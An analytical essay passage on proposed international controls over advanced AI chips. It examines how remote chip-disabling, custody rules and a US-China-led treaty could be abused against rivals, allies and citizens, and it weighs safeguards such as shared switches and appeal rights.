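A government that could disable most of the world's advanced chips would have great power over other countries. It could shut down a rival's data centres at the start of a crisis, stopping banks and military planning as well as AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American project to monopolise superintelligence because China would probably attack it before it succeeded. A custody system in which only the American government could disable the chips might provoke a similar reaction, or persuade China not to use them. Hendrycks and colleagues still suggest chips that disable themselves after crossing a border without authorisation, which would give considerable power to whoever decided which crossings to authorise.

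US allies would have less chance of resisting. Their dependence on American-owned data centres already gives the United States some leverage over them, and the draft treaty would add to it. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council. Each could veto the technical body's decisions, and together they could amend the treaty for everyone. A French company that wanted to train a model with more than 10^22 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. To leave the treaty, France would have to give a year's notice and either place its large clusters under Council-approved control or make them permanently unusable.

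A government could also use custody against its own citizens. If nobody may move or gather chips without permission, officials can refuse permission to an opposition party, a newspaper or an uncooperative university. Inspectors who examine training data may see medical records or journalists' files. The government could use the treaty's system for tracking researchers to watch critics. It could also keep using its own approved chips for surveillance and propaganda, since supervising training does not prevent that.

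Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the treaty, but argue that a race to superintelligence is worse. Without an agreement, they expect one to ten people to end up controlling the most powerful technology. That is a fair reason to fear the race, but it doesn't justify every power in the treaty, because a country could limit large training runs and still give its citizens much better protection from officials.

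The proposed safeguards fall short of that:

- **Private ownership:** companies keep their chips and may go on running existing models, so a government controls the conditions of use without owning everything.
- **Limits on inspectors:** the treaty would log their access to training data and forbid them to remove data or storage devices from the building. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do some inspections and report only whether a site complies.
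- **Shared control of switches:** the United States and China could each hold a switch for the other's clusters, or chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working.
- **Chips in third countries:** governments could place important clusters where a neutral host could seize them if their owner broke the agreement.

Shared switches would stop one government from holding all the power, but in a crisis, each side might want to disable the other's chips before losing its own. A hacker who gained control of a switch could also disable chips. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce both dangers, but it would also let one government protect a violator by refusing.

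These measures do little for a small company or university in a dispute with its own government. The treaty's article on gathering chips gives an owner no procedure for contesting an order to move them. National laws could add one, with a deadline for officials to decide, published reasons for a refusal and an appeal to an independent court. Such a right would depend on courts that are willing to rule against the government, so it would help least in countries where officials are most likely to abuse the system.
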